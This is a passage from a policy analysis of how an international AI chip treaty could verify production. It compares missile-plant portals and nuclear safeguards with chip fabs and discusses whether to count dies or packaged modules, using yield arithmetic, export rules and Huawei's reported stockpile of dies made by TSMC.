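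In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) assumes for a rough calculation that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. At one die per chip, 10,000 chips would fill 8 to 14 carriers, which would fit in a small van. Once cut, the 1,500 dies from one carrier would weigh a little over two kilograms, so a worker could carry them out in a backpack. START could allow metre-wide staff doors because no missile would fit through them, but at a chip plant, staff doors would need guards and searches too.

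Most chips made at an advanced fab are probably not AI chips, although the AI share varies by plant and has been growing. The same machines make processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, and the wafers all leave in identical carriers of nearly identical weight. Monitors at Votkinsk could ignore anything smaller than a missile, but monitors at a fab would need to know which design was on a carrier's wafers before they could ignore it.

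A trained inspector could learn something about the chips by looking at a finished wafer, because the grid of dies is visible. Phone processors are small enough for several hundred to fit on a wafer. But some gaming graphics chips and server processors are very large, like AI chips, so the inspector would need a reference image of each declared design to tell them apart. Opening a carrier in ordinary air could contaminate the wafers, so the inspector would have to examine them in a clean room, either in the plant or at the portal.

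### Lot records, sampled dies and a balance of wafers

Nobody has built a chip portal, so this account of how one could work is an inference. The fab's own records would be a useful starting point. Wafers normally travel through the plant in batches called lots, and software logs which machine worked on each lot, when, and with which photomask. A photomask is a patterned plate that the printing machine uses to project a layer of the design onto the wafer. One exposure can cover at most about 858 square millimetres, so the largest AI dies take up almost a whole exposure, while a phone processor's mask usually carries several copies of the die.

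The plant would declare which mask sets belong to AI chips, and inspectors would compare the lot records with the logs of the printing machines. A plant that recorded an AI lot as a phone lot would then also have to falsify the machine logs and explain why the masks for an AI chip had been used.

Inspectors would also need to check that the records match the wafers. They could choose carriers at random as they leave and compare a few dies in each with the reference images. Baker gives a formula for random checks of this sort. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one of *M* bad items among *N*, the number to examine is about

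ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *M*/*N*).

Suppose a plant ships 4,000 carriers a month and 14 of them contain AI wafers declared as something else. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to open about 660 carriers, or one in six. If the plant spread the 14 carriers over a year, inspectors would have to open one in six all year. The Americans at Votkinsk could open eight canisters a year. Random checks on the scale needed at a fab are expensive, so inspectors would need to use the lot records to choose which carriers to open.

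Random checks at the portal also find nothing if the wafers leave another way. To detect that, inspectors could reconcile shipments with wafer starts, the number of blank wafers on which the plant begins work. In any period,

closing stock = opening stock + starts − shipments − scrap.

A plant that begins a month with 250,000 wafers in process, starts 100,000 more, ships 98,000 and scraps 2,000 should end the month with 250,000. If inspectors find only 249,600, then 400 wafers are missing. Those wafers are 0.4% of the month's starts, but they would fill 16 carriers and could yield 12,000 to 20,400 working AI dies.

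The balance is more precise than accounts of uranium in powder or liquid form, since wafers are separate objects that a plant can number and count. But inspectors need a separate balance for each product, because 400 missing phone wafers would not matter under a treaty on AI chips. They also have to verify scrap. If all 2,000 scrapped wafers in the example carried AI dies and were secretly intact, they could yield 60,000 to 102,000 working dies, far more than the missing wafers could. Deliveries of blank wafers would give an independent check on starts, so inspectors at a chip portal would have to monitor what goes in as well as what comes out, while START's gate procedures covered only what came out.

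### What the inspectors would learn

Measuring a canister revealed very little about the missile, but the checks at a fab would reveal much more. Wafer starts show the plant's capacity and how much of it is idle. Lot records identify customers and show when a new product is coming. Combined with test results, they also show the yield, one of a chip maker's most closely guarded numbers. The records reveal part of the manufacturing process too, because they list its steps in order. Detailed images of dies reveal the designer's circuit layout.

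TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with one another, so inspectors would be handling secrets belonging to many firms besides the plant's owner. START's protocol forbade monitors to disclose what they learned without their own government's consent. This kept the information from the public but not from the inspecting government. In a treaty between the United States and China, the plant's owners and customers would most want to keep their secrets from that government, because it would have its own chip makers to support.

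Several START practices could help at a fab. Under START, the host chose where on the missile the monitors measured, operated the hand-held cameras for them and could examine their equipment before it reached the plant. At a fab, the records could stay on a computer inside the plant, where inspectors could run agreed checks on them and take away only the results. A sealed instrument could compare a die with a reference image and display only "match" or "no match". But both sides would have to trust the computer and the instrument, and establishing that trust in CargoScan took almost two years, even though it made a much simpler measurement.

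Inspectors could start with less sensitive figures, such as total wafer starts and shipments, and ask for the records of particular lots only if the figures did not agree. This would protect most of the plant's secrets most of the time. But a plant able to falsify the totals consistently would never prompt a request for lot records, so inspectors would still have to check some lots at random.

### Baker's sketch of a system for AI chips

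Baker's study, published two years before his report with Kulp and others, has an appendix on how inspectors could verify a state's accounts of its AI chips. He describes it as a demonstration that methods from nuclear arms control could work here, and says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion. In his hypothetical treaty, each state would declare to an international organisation the locations, specifications and unique identifiers of its advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Chips suitable for data centres would be allowed only at declared production, storage, data-centre or destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time.

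Baker then lists ways chips might reach an undeclared place and suggests how to detect each one. A state might declare its chip-making machines but under-report what they produce. To detect this, he proposes putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, tracking the plant's purchases of materials, and continuously monitoring its exits. A state might also hide extra machines in a declared fab, which inspectors could look for by searching the plant and comparing the building with its declared plans. To find a secret fab, he relies on satellites, the sales records of firms that supply fabs, and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Chips could also disappear later from storage, in transit or on the way to destruction, so he adds video surveillance and random checks of identifiers.

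Inspectors would use separate checks to find chips that had already reached an undeclared place. Satellites and records of equipment purchases might reveal a secret data centre. At a declared data centre, inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, search areas that supposedly had none and look for hidden rooms. They would also watch the exits during an inspection, so that nobody could move chips to a room the inspectors had already checked. These later checks could find chips missed at the factory gate, but they would have to cover many more buildings.

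Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared locations. He gives some of them, including the instruments on the machines, at least a 90% chance of detecting a violation. He does not put exit monitoring in this group for under-reported production. This fits the arithmetic of the wafer carrier, which makes a guard at the gate of a fab a much weaker check than a guard at the gate of a missile plant. Baker bases these judgements on the record of nuclear inspections, and no one has tested the methods in a working fab. His cost estimate also assumes that inspectors can verify output without interrupting production, and he warns that the cost could be much higher if they cannot.

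Baker's sketch leaves unclear when a chip starts to count. He writes of monitors looking for undeclared shipments of chips out of fabs, but fabs usually ship wafers or dies that have not yet been packaged. A drafter who adopted his scheme would still have to decide whether these wafers and dies are the "chips" in the state's declaration.

Later proposals also depend on production records. Scher and Thiergart's plan to follow new chips from a stage of manufacture requires a trustworthy record at that stage. The registry in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would rely on auditors. Occasional visits would be cheaper and less intrusive than a permanent portal, but the auditors would depend more on the plant's own logs and would find it harder to detect wafers that left between visits.

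### When the plant is outside the treaty

Votkinsk was in the Soviet Union, a party to the treaty, whose government could order the plant to build a fence and admit foreigners to its gate. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, where the United States and China could not give each other the right to post inspectors. Even the form of an agreement with Taiwan would be contentious, because Beijing claims the island as part of China and would object if Taipei signed as a state, while Taipei would refuse to let Beijing sign on its behalf.

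Inspections have taken place before where the host's legal position was complicated. The INF Treaty had only two original parties, but Soviet inspectors visited American missile bases in Western Europe under separate arrangements with the host countries. The Soviet Union broke up before START entered into force, so Ukraine became a party and American monitors worked at Pavlograd. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in Taiwan, although Taiwan is not a member. An international body might therefore be more acceptable at TSMC's plants than Chinese or American officials. TSMC's customers could also make sharing production records a condition of their orders, but China would have reason to doubt records that only American companies had checked.

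Without access to the plants, the parties could start counting a chip when it enters a party's territory, where customs officers can record it. Chips shipped straight from Taiwan to a data centre in a third country would then go uncounted, even if an American company owned and ran them. Counting chips by owner would close this gap, but it would depend on commercial records and encourage companies to buy through foreign subsidiaries.

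If portals stood only on the parties' own soil, the United States would also see a larger share of China's new AI chips than China would see of America's. American inspectors at Chinese fabs could watch most of the AI chips that China makes for itself, while Chinese inspectors at TSMC's plants in Arizona would see only part of the American supply.

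## Counting from the finished die

A fab ships wafers or loose dies, so a treaty that starts counting at the fab's exit has to make the processor die its accountable item. A die would then count whether or not anyone packaged it. The drafters would still have to define when a die is finished, which could be when its wafer leaves the last processing step, when the die passes its test on the wafer, or when a saw cuts it from the wafer.

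### The last process step, the test or the saw

Suppose a plant finishes 1,000 wafers of an AI processor, each with 63 dies, of which 45 work well enough to sell. If dies count when the wafers leave processing, the state's total rises by 63,000. If they count when they pass the test, it rises by 45,000, up to a few weeks later. If they count only once they are cut from the wafer, the total may not rise at all, because the owner doesn't have to cut the wafers. A company can keep tested wafers whole until a packaging line is ready, so a state could hold any number of working dies without any of them counting.

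An owner could also delay the test, or stop a wafer one layer of wiring short of completion, much as a builder might have left the last concrete out of a silo. START's negotiators dealt with this by setting a deadline for silos, and a chip treaty could do the same. A die might count when its wafer left the last processing step or eight months after the plant began work on the wafer, whichever came first. The deadline would also catch some wafers that chip makers had paused for ordinary reasons, such as a late design change.

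The three events are only weeks apart if the owner doesn't delay, so the choice among them affects the size of the count more than the amount of warning.

### From 63 candidates to an uncertain number of good dies

Engineers use a standard formula to estimate how many whole dies fit on a wafer. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S*, the number is about

π*d*² ÷ 4*S* − π*d* ÷ √(2*S*).

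The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The processor die in NVIDIA's H100 covers 814 square millimetres. On a 300-millimetre wafer, the first term is 86.8 and the second is 23.4, which leaves about 63 candidate dies. The formula ignores the die's exact shape and the gaps for the saw, but an inspector would not have to rely on it. Wafers of the same design normally have the same layout, so the inspector could count the dies on one wafer and multiply by the number of wafers.

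How many of the 63 work depends on defects. The simplest model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre. The share of dies with no defect is then

*Y* = e^(−*AD*),

where *A* is the die's area in square centimetres, here 8.14. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the share is 44%, or about 28 dies per wafer. With half as many defects it is 67%, or about 42 dies. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than this model predicts. Epoch AI's range for advanced processes, 50 to 85% working, corresponds in the model to between 0.085 and 0.02 defects per square centimetre.

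A die with a defect can often still be sold. The H100's die has 144 identical blocks of processing cores, but NVIDIA sells it with 132 switched on, or 114 in a version that fits an ordinary server slot, so a die with a few bad blocks can become a normal H100. Suppose the blocks cover 60% of the die, a defect there disables only one block, and a defect anywhere else ruins the die. With an average of 0.814 defects per die, the usable share is e^(−0.4 × 0.814), or 72%, ignoring the tiny chance of more than 12 bad blocks. That gives about 45 usable dies per wafer, 28 flawless and 17 salvaged.

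| What the treaty counts | Dies per wafer | Dies from 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Every whole die on a finished wafer | 63 | 630,000 |
| Dies with enough working blocks to sell as an H100 | 45 | 450,000 |
| Dies with no defect at all | 28 | 280,000 |

These figures assume an illustrative defect rate, but the gap between the rows would exist at any realistic rate. The middle row also depends on a commercial judgement, because a company decides how many working blocks a product needs based on what customers will pay for and how many dies it hopes to sell. It may throw away a die with 110 good blocks when demand is weak, but create a cheaper product for such dies when demand is strong. If the treaty counted only "good" dies and let the maker define "good", a state could set a high standard, keep the rejects and use them later.

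The parties could set their own pass mark, such as half of a design's blocks working, and retest some of the rejects. They could also count all 63 candidates on each wafer at first and deduct the failures once inspectors had seen them destroyed. Either method would let inspectors work out the plant's yield. To keep the yield secret, the parties could agree to count a fixed share of the candidates, as START assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. If they chose 70% and a plant achieved 85%, about 95,000 working dies from 10,000 wafers would go uncounted.

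### Why a treaty might start this early

Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 plants that can make these dies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made fabs report on their customers because "only a small number" of fabs can make the chips that American export controls restrict. The same rule lists 33 approved chip designers and 24 approved packaging and testing companies. Not all of the 24 can package AI chips, but the list gives some idea of how the supply chain widens after the fab.

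The finished die is also the earliest object an inspector could recognise as an AI processor, because a blank wafer can become any kind of chip. Once the last layer is in place, the die's circuits limit how many calculations it can make per second, and no later step raises that limit.

If counting starts later, a state can build a die bank without exceeding its limit. Dies are small and keep well in storage, and Epoch AI assumes that packaging, final assembly and testing take only about eight weeks. The state could therefore turn the stored dies into working chips within months if it had enough packaging capacity and HBM.

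Small quantities could matter under a strict treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that no one may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. One wafer with 45 usable H100 dies holds nearly three times that limit. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under its plan, the coalition would track new chips as factories produce them, which is practical because the supply chain is concentrated.

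### The dies that Huawei reportedly obtained from TSMC

The best-known die bank belongs to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips. American export rules bar TSMC from making these chips for Huawei, but Huawei reportedly obtained them through the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. According to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, the analyst Dylan Patel said Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which passed on about 2.9 million dies. MEXC reports that TSMC has cut ties with Sophgo and told the American authorities about the transactions. Citing Reuters, MEXC also reports TSMC's statement that it has not supplied Huawei directly since September 2020. Sophgo said in October 2024 that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

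Published estimates run from 2 million dies to about 3 million. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for the Ascend 910B and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, put the figure at more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives about 3 million as the estimate of both SemiAnalysis and the analyst Lennart Heim. These figures do not contradict each other, because the officials gave a minimum, but TSMC's production records, which could show the actual number, are not public.

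A 910B chip uses one of these dies and the newer 910C uses two. Before any losses in packaging, the estimated 2 million to 3 million dies are enough for 1 million to 1.5 million 910Cs, a difference of half a million finished chips.

The count would also have depended on when a die started to count. 3DTested gives the die's area as 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer by the standard formula. If 70% of them worked, TSMC would have processed about 52,000 wafers to supply 2.9 million good dies. The same order would have counted as about 4.1 million dies under a treaty that included every die on a finished wafer.

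The dies were of limited use without memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of HBM from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, and shipped 7 million in the month between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced HBM controls, and the deadline for full compliance. After that, some HBM reportedly reached China inside other products. Notebookcheck describes memory that manufacturers attached loosely to chips so that the buyer could remove it.

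In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, including 653,000 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, which have one die each rather than two, these chips needed about 1.46 million dies. They thought Huawei could have shipped 1,175,000 chips with enough HBM. For 2026 they forecast at most about 300,000 910Cs, because the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks. They expected there to be enough processor dies for more than 5 million chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, could by then make Ascend dies in large numbers, although its yields on dies of that size were poor.

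These were forecasts by analysts who argue for tighter export controls, and other observers saw less of a shortage. CSIS thought Huawei probably had enough HBM for its TSMC dies, and TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reports that CSIS expected the stock to last for more than a year of production. Both accounts could be right if the stock lasted through most of 2025 and then ran down.

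If a treaty had counted only packaged modules, these dies would have entered the count gradually, as Huawei packaged them. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to last up to nine months beyond September 2025, so other states would have had no official figure for the remaining stock for well over a year. A treaty that counted dies could have included them all when they left TSMC. But it would have attributed them to the wrong company, because TSMC's customer on paper was Sophgo. Inspectors who checked only declared AI designs might have missed them. A size limit would have been a useful backstop, because the 910B's die is about six times the size of the one in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor, whose die 3DTested puts at 107 square millimetres.

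### Problems with counting dies

A bare die computes nothing until it has a package and, nearly always, HBM. Counting dies would have overstated what Huawei could run in 2025 if HBM was as scarce as Patel and colleagues believed. START offers a partial precedent for counting dies, because it treated the first stage of an American missile as a whole missile, although a first stage cannot reach a target alone. But the United States could presumably make the other stages whenever it wanted, whereas China could not easily make more HBM. If memory is the scarce part, the parties learn more about usable computing power by counting HBM stacks as well as dies. They should still count the dies, because a memory shortage can end, and any stockpiled dies will then become usable at short notice.

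The same die design can also be used in several products. NVIDIA has used one design in the H100, in the H200, which has more memory, and in the H20, a version for China with about 15% of the H100's peak speed. It has sold another design in gaming cards and data-centre accelerators. An inspector at the fab cannot know which product a die will go into, since the company may not have decided. The treaty could count each die as if it were going into the most powerful product that uses its design, then lower the count once the maker had permanently disabled part of the die. Until then, the count would be too high for dies meant for weaker products. In April 2025, NVIDIA had an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that it could not sell. If their dies had been counted as H100 dies, they would have added 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 90,000 to 105,000 based on the H20's peak speed.

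Packaging destroys some good dies, and the parties would have to deduct these from the count. With Epoch AI's packaging yields of 95 to 99%, a state that packages 1 million dies loses between 10,000 and 50,000. Baker assumed that a serious violation would need at least 10,000 chips, so a state could hide enough dies for a violation by falsely reporting them as destroyed. The parties could refuse to deduct any die until inspectors had checked its remains. A later starting point would avoid this extra work, because a module that fails before it counts needs no deduction.

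A treaty that counted dies would give a wafer-scale processor the same weight as an H100 die. Cerebras Systems, an American company, makes one such processor, the WSE-3, from almost a whole wafer. It covers 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of the H100's die. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, it would have about 46 defects, so Cerebras gives it spare cores and connections that route around them.

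A limit on computing power would solve this. The American export rules already have a suitable measure, total processing performance, which is

2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (length in bits of the numbers multiplied),

added up over every processing unit on the chip. A chip that makes 150 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. The H100 scores about 15,800. Dividing the same circuits among more or fewer dies does not change the total. The WSE-3 also gives a reason to start early, because it keeps its working memory on the wafer itself and needs no HBM. A finished wafer of this kind is closer to a working machine than a finished H100 die is, and a limited supply of HBM would do nothing to hold up its use.

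### The American presumption about unpackaged dies

In January 2025, shortly after the discovery that TSMC had made dies for Huawei, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule that lists approved designers and packagers. The rule covers processors and other logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one. When a fab or packaging company wants to export one of these chips, or transfer it within a country, the bureau presumes that it is a data-centre product in category 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled category of AI chips. Chips in this category score at least 4,800 on the performance measure, or at least 1,600 if they also score at least 5.92 per square millimetre of advanced die area. Unless the company overcomes the presumption, it must follow the licensing rules for that category.

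It can do so with a data sheet or other statement from a trusted designer showing that the chip falls below these thresholds. Trusted designers are either "approved", meaning they are on the bureau's list, or "authorised". Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, have no ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and agree to give the fab information that the fab must pass on to the bureau.

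Alternatively, the company that packages the chip can vouch for the number of transistors in the finished package. That company must be either on the approved list or a fab that packages its own dies outside Macau and the embargoed countries. The package must contain fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The rule gives no higher figure for 2028, which may be an oversight.

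The packager estimates the number of transistors by multiplying each advanced logic die's area by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results for all such dies in the package. If the process can fit 90 million, the 665-square-millimetre Ascend die has an estimated 60 billion transistors, far above the limit, while the 107-square-millimetre phone processor has under 10 billion. At the same density, a 300-square-millimetre die comes to 27 billion and passes alone, but two of them in one package come to 54 billion and fail. The estimate can be well above the true number, so companies may use the design file instead in close cases.

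The bureau chose these tests because a fab often cannot tell how powerful a customer's chip will be. Contracts may forbid the fab to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The fab knows which process it used and can learn the transistor count from the packager. An earlier warning sign, 50 billion transistors together with HBM, had missed chips that exceeded the performance threshold with fewer transistors. The bureau also feared that a customer would order dies just below the warning level and have someone else combine them into a more powerful package. Customers could evade a treaty that counted only dies above a certain size in the same way.

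The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from the end of that month. Originally, only designers that had applied for approval could use the authorised route after 13 April 2026, and for no more than 180 days after they applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. According to S&P Global, the bureau said it needed more time to process applications.

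The presumption is the useful idea for a treaty. As with START's treatment of missile canisters, the party that wants an exception has to provide the evidence. But it applies very broadly. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Lin and Harithas point out that the rule also affects chips with no connection to AI, and that the government could refuse an export because nobody trustworthy had vouched for the chip. They also mention reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders for packaging in China, even to plants of approved companies. The rule is also a limited precedent because it does not cap or count dies. The presumption applies when a fab or packager wants to export or transfer a die, and it does not bind anyone else who later holds the die.

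### Where nuclear safeguards begin

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to decide how early in the production of nuclear fuel to begin full accounting. A mill turns uranium ore into a concentrate, which a conversion plant purifies so that it can be made into reactor fuel or enriched. Under the agency's 1972 standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, full procedures apply once the material is pure enough for either use and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. They also apply when a state imports such material. Inspectors call this the starting point of safeguards.

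The agency starts counting uranium when it is ready for the next important step, which is long before it could be used in a bomb. If the agency waited until the uranium was usable in a weapon, the remaining steps could be too quick for anyone to respond. By the same reasoning, a die would start to count when it was ready for packaging, even though it could not yet compute on its own. Passing the test on the wafer is the closest equivalent to the purity requirement for uranium. However, the agency can measure a sample's purity against a technical standard, whereas the standard for a good die is partly commercial unless the parties fix it themselves.

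Nuclear safeguards impose lighter duties before the starting point of the full procedures. A state generally has to report its imports and exports of uranium concentrate for nuclear use, but mines and mills are outside the full procedures. A chip treaty could likewise require reports on wafer starts and on unfinished wafers that cross a border, and begin the full count only with finished dies. These reports would make it harder for a plant to avoid the count by sending nearly complete wafers abroad for their last layers.

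In 2003 the agency changed how it applies the starting point. It had begun full accounting with the final products of conversion plants, but it decided that uranium already pure enough at an earlier stage inside the plant should count too. Otherwise a state could have kept suitable material in an intermediate form and claimed it was not yet a product. Drafters of a chip treaty could prevent similar evasion by defining a finished die according to the work that remains to be done on it, whatever the plant calls that stage.

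Most fabs make many kinds of chips, so the parties would also need a way to decide which finished dies count. Under the American rule, an advanced manufacturing process is enough to raise the presumption, whatever the die's size. A company can overcome it with a trusted designer's statement or a low enough estimate of the transistors in the finished package.

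## Counting from the packaged module

The American rule on unpackaged dies requires a fab to find out what a package will contain before the package exists. A treaty could instead make the packaged module its accountable item. The parties would then know much more about each chip they counted, but they would not count loose dies or loose memory.

### From loose dies to a tested module

Most large AI modules are packaged using TSMC's CoWoS process or a similar one. The packaging plant starts with a second kind of wafer, which holds a grid of interposers. In the basic version, an interposer is a slab of silicon with wiring but no transistors. In a newer version, CoWoS-L, the interposer is mostly resin, with small silicon bridges under the gaps between dies. SemiMedia (2025) reported a forecast that demand for CoWoS-L would overtake demand for the basic version by mid-2025.

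Machines place processor dies that have passed testing, along with HBM stacks from a memory maker, face down on the interposer wafer. Thousands of tiny solder bumps under each die meet matching contacts on the wafer. The plant heats the wafer to bond them, fills the gaps under the dies with resin and moulds more resin around them. It then grinds down the back of the wafer to expose the ends of vertical copper connections, adds larger bumps there, and saws the wafer into separate assemblies. This completes the chip-on-wafer stage. Next, the plant solders each assembly to a substrate, a thicker base that carries power and signals to and from the circuit board, and usually adds a metal lid or frame. It then tests the finished module. Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for all this work and final assembly.

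The two halves of the process can happen at different companies, since TSMC has passed some of the substrate work to outside packaging firms. A rule that counts a module "when it leaves the packaging plant" so has to specify which plant. If it means the second one, a state could store assemblies between the two plants, with their processors and memory already joined, and none of them would count. The parties could close this gap by counting an assembly when it first leaves the building where its memory was attached, or eight weeks after the memory was attached, whichever comes first. Few assemblies counted this way would fail later, since packaging yields are 95 to 99%.

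### What an inspector can measure

The circuits on a die set its maximum calculating speed, but a processor runs below that speed when it has to wait for data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives this as a reason for controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM), explaining that as processors get faster, memory must also grow in capacity and speed or part of the processor's capability is wasted. The memory is in place by the end of packaging, so an inspector can then tell an H100, which has 80 gigabytes, from an H200, which has the same die but 141 gigabytes.

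Inspectors cannot tell how much memory a module has just by looking at it. The H100 has six blocks beside its processor die, but one of them is a blank that only keeps the package mechanically even. The final test is more reliable, because the equipment runs the module and detects which processing blocks work and how much memory responds. Inspectors could pick modules at random and repeat the test with a program the parties had agreed on. The test would not settle how quickly modules exchange data, which depends on the board and the server, or how much power each one draws, which the owner's software can change.

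The parties would also have to agree on which measure of speed to use. NVIDIA's product page for the Vera Rubin rack describes an installation of 40,000 Rubin GPUs with a total speed of 160 exaflops (160 billion billion operations a second) for 16-bit numbers and 700 exaflops for 8-bit numbers. That is 4,000 trillion and 17,500 trillion operations a second per module, compared with about 990 trillion and 1,980 trillion for an H100. One Rubin module would therefore count as about four H100-equivalents by the 16-bit measure and nearly nine by the 8-bit measure. A cap of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents would allow about 250,000 Rubin modules by the 16-bit measure, but only about 113,000 by the 8-bit measure.

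Modules are also the form in which companies sell chips, singly or inside larger machines, so inspectors can check a declared number of modules against invoices and customs papers. When a company moves dies between its own plants, there may be no such records outside the company. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could tell today's AI chips from phone chips and other processors by their large amounts of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI.

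But the definition should not require HBM. NVIDIA's L40S, a data-centre card, has ordinary graphics memory soldered to the board around the processor's package. It scores above 4,800 on the American performance measure, enough for the most tightly controlled category. If a treaty defined a module as processor dies joined with HBM, the L40S would never count. A definition based on the finished package's performance would include it, although its memory would not be known until the board was complete.

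### How much the world can package

Companies state CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers per month. Zeng, an analyst at the research firm IDC, reported in March 2026 that TSMC had raised its monthly targets to 125,000 interposer wafers and 165,000 wafers made with its 3-nanometre process (Zeng, 2026). The two kinds of wafer are not equivalent. A module with two of the largest processor dies and eight HBM stacks needs an interposer of roughly 2,500 square millimetres, and by the formula for dies on a wafer, about 15 of these fit on one wafer. If all 125,000 interposer wafers carried such modules, they would use 3.75 million processor dies a month. At 45 usable dies per wafer, the illustrative figure for the H100, those dies would come from about 83,000 processor wafers.

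In June, TrendForce (2026) relayed higher estimates from investors, as reported by a Taiwanese newspaper. They said TSMC could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month during 2026, and that other packaging companies could add 50,000 to 60,000. Demand exceeded supply by around 20% at the time, and the investors expected the gap to fall to about 10% by the end of the year.

This shortage is part of the case for counting modules. While every line is fully booked, a secret order has to displace an open one, and the customer who loses out will notice. A few companies also account for most of the demand. SemiMedia published a forecast for 2025 in which NVIDIA accounted for 63% of CoWoS demand, Broadcom for 13%, and AMD and Marvell for 8% each. Some of these companies also use CoWoS for network chips, but inspectors would have far fewer unrelated products to sort through than at a fab that makes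 phone processors.

But a shortage is a poor basis for a treaty that may last decades, and this one was already easing. Packaging capacity has also grown faster than analysts expected. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cited a projection of 90,000 wafers a month at TSMC by the end of 2026. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES projected 88,000 for the same date. TSMC's target in March 2026 was about 40% above both.

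One reason is that packaging equipment is cheaper. TrendForce reports that, according to equipment suppliers, the most advanced fabs need lithography machines that cost more than $150 million each, and CoWoS lines do not. Buildings are also easier to find. TSMC bought a plant in Tainan, Taiwan, from the display-panel maker Innolux and planned to start packaging chips there on a small scale by the end of 2025. A state that wanted to package chips in secret could also convert an existing factory, and satellite images would show no new building.

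If the June estimates are right, companies other than TSMC will have between a quarter and a third of the world's CoWoS capacity, and inspectors would have to cover their plants as well. Baker's lower figure for a serious violation, 10,000 chips, would require about 670 interposer wafers at 15 modules each. That is less than half a percent of one month's worldwide capacity. Spread over a year, it is about 56 wafers a month, which a small line could handle.

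A secret packaging line would still need dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only three companies make HBM in quantity, so records of where their stacks went could expose the line even if inspectors had not found it. This check would be weaker in a country that has its own memory industry or that bought a large stock of HBM before the treaty began.

### Stocks of dies and memory

A treaty that counted only modules would miss HBM in a warehouse as well as die banks like Huawei's. A state could lawfully keep both, then package them when it decided to leave the treaty.

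A state's packaging capacity would determine how fast it could turn stored dies and HBM stacks into modules. Suppose a state has 2 million dies and 8 million stacks in storage, enough for 1 million modules with two dies and eight stacks each. If its lines process 10,000 interposer wafers a month, it can make 150,000 modules a month and use up the stock in almost seven months. At 40,000 wafers a month, it needs less than two months. Other states would have much less time to respond in the second case, even though the number of counted modules was the same at the start. If modules are the accountable item, the parties have good reason to declare their packaging capacity too, and perhaps to limit it.

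The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would do part of this. Monitoring would begin with the fabrication of processor dies and HBM and continue through testing, packaging and assembly, so the parties would know about stocks of dies and HBM before anyone packaged them. The treaty's governing council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, to prevent a state from building up spare production capacity that it could use for a breakout. Where monitoring was not feasible, production would have to stop. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip in these provisions to an annex, so it does not settle whether a die in storage is a chip or part of one.

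### Seventy-two processors or 144

Drafters who choose the module should avoid calling it a "GPU", because NVIDIA has used that word for both the module and the die. It named its Blackwell rack NVL72 after the 72 modules inside. In March 2025, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the next rack would be called Vera Rubin NVL144, although it too would have 72 modules with two dies each. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU*, Huang explained that the company would now count dies.

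The new name was still in use that October, when NVIDIA showed the hardware in Washington. HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI Superchip* describes modules with two dies and 288 gigabytes of memory each, in a rack with 144 in its name. TweakTown's *NVIDIA shows off its next-gen Vera Rubin Superchip at GTC Washington* calls each two-die module a GPU, then says the rack has 144 GPUs. That would mean 288 dies, twice the real number.

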